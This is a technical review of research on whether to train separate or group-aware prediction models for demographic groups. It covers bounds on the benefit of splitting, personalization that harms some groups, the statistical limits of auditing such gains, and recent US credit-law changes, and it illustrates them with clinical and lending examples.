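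Theorem 3 gives bounds for any class of models. Let h₀ and h₁ be the best models in the class for each group, let Dₛ be the average of |h₁(x) − h₀(x)| over group s, and let λ be the average of the two models' losses on their own groups. Then

½·max(D₀, D₁) − T − 3λ ≤ benefit ≤ min(D₀, D₁).

The upper bound holds because, if both groups use h₀, group 0's loss stays the same and group 1's loss rises by no more than the disagreement between h₀ and h₁. Having both models therefore helps little if they mostly agree.

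The lower bound is much more demanding. If the split models have an average loss of 10%, the term 3λ subtracts 30 percentage points. The bound then guarantees nothing unless the models disagree on more than 60% of people in one of the groups, even when the feature distributions are identical. The authors assume that λ is small, and suggest that an organization with inaccurate split models should change its model class before considering splitting.

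When both the models and the feature distributions differ, the bounds do not determine the benefit. The authors conjecture that it shrinks as the class becomes richer, as it did in the interval example. They support this with a bound for neural networks with one hidden layer of k units. The bound resembles the one in Theorem 1, but has an extra term that falls in proportion to 1/√k.

### Comparison with the cost of coupling

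Dwork and colleagues had already defined a related quantity, the cost of coupling. For a given class of models, it is

max over distributions of [lowest loss of a coupled classifier − lowest loss of separate classifiers],

with the loss averaged over the whole population. They proved that it is at least 1/4 for linear regression with squared error, for linear yes-or-no classifiers and for decision trees of limited size. For linear classifiers, they used a yes-or-no version of their example with opposite rules for the two groups. A single linear classifier must get at least one of the four combinations of feature and group wrong, which is a quarter of the people if all four are equally common.

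The cost of coupling describes the worst possible population for a model class, whereas the benefit-of-splitting describes one particular population. Wang and colleagues also consider the worst case, and find populations with a benefit of at least 1/2 for linear classifiers and decision trees. Their proof uses a hypothetical population in which everyone has the same features and the best models for the two groups give opposite predictions.

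A coupled model would solve that case. It would also solve the clinic's, where it could predict 20% for one group and 60% for the other. The benefit-of-splitting compares split models with blind ones, so it combines the value of knowing a person's group with the value of giving each group its own weights. The cost of coupling measures only the second. An organization that finds a large benefit-of-splitting has a reason to use group membership, but it may not need separate models.

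### Forty public datasets

Wang and colleagues tested Theorem 3 on 40 datasets from OpenML, a public repository. Like Dwork and colleagues, they used the first two-valued feature as a stand-in for the sensitive attribute. Each group had between 8,000 and 10,000 data points, which kept small samples from distorting the comparison. They trained blind and split versions of logistic regression models and of decision trees with a depth of 7. They also measured how often the split models disagreed, and estimated the distance between the feature distributions with a small neural network that predicted group membership.

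Splitting brought little benefit where the split models largely agreed. The bounds guaranteed a large benefit for only two datasets, numbers 122 and 1169, and both showed one. In the undetermined region, where both the models and the feature distributions differed, every dataset gained noticeably from splitting with logistic regression. With decision trees, some of these datasets, such as number 1240, gained little, which fits the conjecture about richer models.

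The agreement at the two extremes is weak evidence for the theory, because the theorem already implies it for well-trained models. It is more informative that the lower bound seldom applied. So an organization deciding whether to use a separate model for each group will usually have to train both kinds of model and compare them.

Like Dwork and colleagues' tests, the experiment is limited by its use of arbitrary groups. It also leaves out coupled models and the small minorities for whom the decision whether to split is hardest. With few samples, splitting is no longer guaranteed to be harmless, and the paper's Theorem 4 adds a penalty that grows as the smaller group shrinks.

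### Biased records and remaining gaps

The theory relies on recorded outcomes being correct. Suppose that 60% of each group in the clinic has the disease, but doctors have diagnosed only a third of the cases in group 0. The records then show rates of 20% and 60%, and the benefit-of-splitting is again 0.2. A separate model for group 0 would predict 20%, which is 40 points below the true rate, while the blind model's prediction of 40% would be only 20 points too low. Splitting would therefore remove all of the loss measured against the records, but double the true error for the underdiagnosed group.

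Wang and colleagues list differences in labeling, along with inherent differences and differences in sampling, among the reasons groups' data diverge. But the benefit-of-splitting does not depend on the reason, so an organization needs other evidence to find out why its labeling functions differ.

Another objection is that split classifiers may leave one group with far more errors than the other. A smaller gap earns no credit under the definition, and splitting could even widen it. The authors accept this, but reply that forcing error rates to be equal can make a model considerably less accurate. They also appeal to two principles of medical ethics, doing no harm and doing good. On this view, a gap is tolerable if no group does worse than under the best blind model and each group's model is as accurate as possible. Wang and colleagues give the same reply in the conference version.

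This is persuasive for diagnosis, where patients generally benefit from an accurate prediction even when it is bad news, but less so for loans. If the 20% and 60% were chances of repaying, splitting would lower the score of everyone in group 0 from 40% to 20%. Their predictions would be more accurate, but fewer of them might get loans.

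## 2022 to 2026: limited data, tests of personalized models and the law

With unlimited data, the best separate models never make a group worse off, but in practice a small group may have very little data for training its own model. Suppose that 20% of the patients in both of a clinic's groups have a disease, so separate models have no advantage. An estimate of this rate is off by about 1 percentage point on average when it is based on 1,000 patients, and by about 13 percentage points when it is based on only the 5 patients in a small group.

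In the 2021 paper, Wang and colleagues also considered an organization that trains on n₀ people from one group and n₁ from the other. Let ĥ be the blind classifier with the lowest worst-group error in this sample, and let ĥ₀ and ĥ₁ be the classifiers with the lowest error on their own groups. Sample-limited splitting is

max{L₀(ĥ), L₁(ĥ)} − max{L₀(ĥ₀), L₁(ĥ₁)},

where L₀ and L₁ are the losses on new people from each group. Unlike the benefit-of-splitting, this difference can be negative.

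### The bound for finite samples

Theorem 4 applies to classifiers that answer yes or no. With probability at least 1 − δ,

½·max(D̂₀, D̂₁) − T̂ − 3λ − Ω ≤ sample-limited splitting ≤ min(D̂₀, D̂₁) + Ω.

- D̂ₛ is the share of the sample from group s on which ĥ₀ and ĥ₁ disagree.
- T̂ is the total variation distance between the features in the two samples.
- λ is the average of the split classifiers' error rates on their training data.
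- Ω is 4·max over s of √[(2D·ln(6nₛ) + 2·ln(8/δ))/nₛ]. Here D is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the model class can label in every possible way.

A linear model with 10 features has a VC dimension of 11. With δ = 0.05, Ω takes these values:

| People per group | Ω |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.80 |
| 8,000 | 0.70 |
| 100,000 | 0.22 |

Losses lie between 0 and 1, so with 1,000 people per group the theorem doesn't rule out any possible outcome. The lower bound can guarantee a gain only if Ω is below 0.5, because half the disagreement is at most 0.5. Getting Ω that low takes about 17,000 people per group, even if both models are perfect and the groups have identical features. Wang and colleagues used at most 10,000 people per group in their experiment on 40 datasets.

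More data would not always help, because λ includes errors due to chance. Suppose 20% of one group and 60% of the other have a disease, and the features add no further information. The best yes-or-no predictions are then wrong for 20% of the first group and 40% of the second, and the lower bound subtracts 0.9 however large the sample. T̂ can also mislead when features are finely measured, such as exact income. Two samples may share hardly any exact values, which puts T̂ close to 1 even if both come from the same distribution.

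The theorem therefore identifies the relevant factors but is rarely enough to decide whether to split. Wang and colleagues left open exactly when sample-limited splitting is positive.

### Groups that lose accuracy

An organization can also train the models and compare their errors group by group, as Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, did for clinical predictions. They call a model personalized if it uses group attributes, so the term covers both coupled and split classifiers. Let R_g be the error on group g, h₀ the blind model, and h_g the personalized model when a person reports belonging to group g. A model makes "fair use" of group attributes if it meets two conditions for every group:

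- Rationality: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀), so the group does at least as well as under the blind model.
- Envy-freeness: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′) for every other group g′, so its members would not get more accurate predictions by claiming to belong elsewhere.

People who want accurate predictions then have no reason to hide or misreport their group. A loan applicant who just wants a high score may still have one.

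One of their examples is a logistic regression that screens 1,152 people for sleep apnea. These are its error rates on the training data:

| Group | People | Blind model | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
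| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Using age and sex improves the model's performance overall but worsens it for younger men and older women. The model is a coupled classifier that adds one fixed amount for sex and another for age group, so it cannot represent a combination whose risk differs from the sum of the two. Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with 101 invented people. All the young men and old women have positive outcomes, and all the young women and old men have negative ones. A blind model, which ignores age and sex, predicts a negative outcome for everyone and makes 50 errors. The best coupled model makes 24, but it misclassifies every young woman, all of whom the blind model classified correctly.

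Separate models for each combination of age and sex avoid this problem, but each model has less data to learn from. On test data for sleep apnea, separate models lowered the overall error by 7.0 points but raised one group's error by 7.8 points. The coupled model raised the overall error by 1.0 point. In another dataset, with 7,797 patients grouped by HIV status and age, separate models lowered the overall error by 0.4 points but raised one group's error by 23.3 points.

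Suriyakumar and colleagues tested six clinical datasets and found that the usual coupled logistic regression significantly violated fair use, measured by error rate, in four of them. They used a 10% significance level, so some of these violations may be due to chance. No method of using group attributes avoided violations in every case, and they recommend checking each model.

### Verifying a gain for every group

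Such a check needs enough people in each group. Calmon and Ustun worked on this problem with Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, a 2022 conference paper. They define the benefit of personalization as the smallest gain in accuracy that any group receives:

γ = min over g of [R_g(h₀) − R_g(h_g)].

This is stricter than comparing the worst-off groups. If personalization changes two groups' error rates from 30% and 20% to 25% and 24%, the worst-off group's error falls by 5 points, but γ is −4 points because the second group's error rises. On the adult income dataset, a personalized model lowered the overall error from 19.5% to 19.3% but was less accurate for six of eight groups. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points for the largest group, with 14,939 people, and fell by 2.8 points for a group of 667 nonwhite men.

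Suppose an auditor wants to know whether every group gains at least ε or at least one group loses. The auditor can wrongly approve a harmful model or wrongly reject a helpful one. With d groups of m people each, Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a lower limit on these errors that holds for even the best test, in the worst case:

sum of the two error rates ≥ 1 − (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2)/√d.

The limit holds for the sum of the two rates. They state it for the average, but that cannot be right, because the limit can approach 100% and a coin toss has an average of 50%.

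Four yes-or-no attributes divide 50,000 people into 16 groups of 3,125. If the required gain is 1 percentage point, the two error rates must add up to at least 53%, an average of about 27%. With three attributes, the formula gives no minimum error above zero. With 8 billion records, about one for everyone on Earth, the average error is at least 6% for 18 attributes and 49% for 19.

The paper's rule of thumb is that each group should contain more people than there are groups. This is too lenient, since the example with 16 groups meets it easily. The size of the gain, ε, matters far more, and halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

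Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, tightened the limit and extended it to groups of unequal size and to numerical predictions. For yes-or-no predictions and equal groups, an auditor can keep the average error below v only if

m ≥ ln(1 + 4d(1 − 2v)²)/ln(1 + ε²).

Testing for a 1-point gain with an average error of 25% requires about 11,000 people in each of two groups for one attribute. Two attributes require about 16,100 in each of four groups, or 64,400 in total. A dataset of 50,000 people therefore meets the minimum for only one attribute, whereas the older formula allowed three. Meeting the minimum is necessary for a reliable test but not sufficient.

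The formula may also overstate the number of people needed in each group, because it is for the case where the two models give different predictions for everyone. Real models usually give the same prediction for most people. If the predictions differ for only 10% of people, the general version of the theorem lowers the minimum for one attribute to about 1,100 per group. An auditor can measure how often the predictions differ without knowing any true outcomes.

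Cornelis and colleagues applied their method to hospital data to ask whether age and race help predict a stay of more than three days. Adding these attributes raised accuracy by 0.63 points for white patients over 45 and lowered it by 2.16 points for the 696 younger nonwhite patients. They calculated that any test for a required gain of 0.2 points would have an average error above 40%. This result is fairly robust, since their theorem still gives about 45% if the models disagree on only a tenth of patients. When the model predicted the length of stay in days, accuracy rose for all four groups, and they did not find this limit on testing.

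### Blind networks that infer the group

All these comparisons depend on a clear distinction between models that use group membership and models that do not. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, also from 2022, by Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, questions this distinction for neural networks. They trained networks on photographs of celebrities to predict attributes such as smiling. The training penalized differences between groups, such as men and women, in the share of positive predictions. Once trained, the networks received only the photograph.

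The authors then tried to recover each person's group from the network's last layer with a simple linear classifier. In 71 of 72 pairs of attributes, a stronger penalty tended to make the group easier to recover. In networks that predicted attractiveness, the classifier's accuracy in recovering sex rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

A network may contain this information without using it, so Lohaus and colleagues built a model that uses it openly. One output, f(x), predicts the target attribute, and another, g(x), predicts the person's sex. They combined the two as

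F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂,

which has nearly the same effect as a separate cutoff for each inferred sex. The combination fits into a single output, so the finished network has the same structure as an ordinary one. On some tasks its decisions closely matched those of the penalized networks. The authors could also identify people who would have received a positive decision if they had looked like the other sex.

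The penalized networks are group-blind by the Harvard papers' definition, but their decisions can come close to those of a model with group-specific cutoffs. Lipton and colleagues had shown this in a simulation with hair length as the proxy, and the experiments with photographs found it in networks that learned the proxy themselves. The effect may be weaker when the data reveal less about group membership than a face does. Lohaus and colleagues do not expect it from methods that train a network to remove group information.

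They argue that the penalized networks engage in disparate treatment and are probably unlawful in many situations in the United States. If courts agreed, a correction could be unlawful even if group membership were left out of the model's inputs.

### Age, race and sex in American law

Wang and colleagues recommend split classifiers only where they are legal and ethical and harm no group. The 2019 repair also requires that treating groups differently be allowed, since it alters data for only one group. As an example of lawful use, the 2021 paper cites the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which lets a lender consider age if it does so fairly.

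The example still holds, but Regulation B, the CFPB rules that implement the act, protects applicants aged 62 or older. None of the 2026 amendments summarized in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* concerns age in credit scoring. A bank could still train a separate model for older customers, but the most accurate model might be unlawful if it lowered their scores.

The rules on disparate impact have changed much more. Executive Order 14281, of April 23, 2025, directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). A year later, the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that there is no disparate-impact liability under the credit act, in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, Berry (2026)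 reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Title VII still covers hiring tests with a disparate impact. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a suit against the credit rule by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association on October 29. NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs, argues that the rule contradicts 50 years of consistent practice.

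The CFPB also barred lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, which serve disadvantaged borrowers. Federal credit rules now put less pressure on lenders to close gaps between groups and further limit how they can use race or sex to do so.

States can take the opposite approach. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reported the association's argument that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. Even a blind correction could raise the same objection if it works by inferring race.

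### Race in a model for kidney patients

In medicine, the dispute is more about whether using race helps patients. Suriyakumar and colleagues studied 2,066 critically ill patients with acute kidney injury who were receiving continuous dialysis. About 51% died in intensive care. The authors trained a blind model, a coupled model with sex and race, and a separate model for each of six groups. The table gives the reduction in error compared with the blind model, in percentage points:

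| Group | Coupled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| White women | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Other women | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Black men | −2.7 | 15.6 |
| White men | 8.1 | 3.7 |
| Other men | −1.9 | 1.3 |

Doctors who favor using race argue that it can stand in for biological differences or for social conditions that affect health. The results for the separate models support them in one respect, since every group did better with these models than with the blind model. The coupled model's results support the opposing view, because it significantly harmed Black men and men in the "other" category. Men in the "other" category would have had an error rate 5.6 points lower if they had reported a different race.

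Opponents also object to using race in accurate models, because these can make differences in health look like the result of an unchangeable trait and draw attention away from their social causes. Leaving race out does not fully answer this concern, because other medical data may reveal a patient's race. Suriyakumar and colleagues would use race for prediction only when there is evidence of a gain, but would still collect it to measure how well a model works for each group.

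The gains from separate models are not yet strong evidence of this kind. The test set was a fifth of the data, about 413 patients, or roughly 70 per group if the groups were equal. With so few patients, a test for a 1-point gain in every group would have an average error of nearly 50% in the worst case, according to the theorem by Cornelis and colleagues. The 33-point gain for Black women is less likely to be due to chance, but it is measured against a blind model that was wrong about 59% of them.
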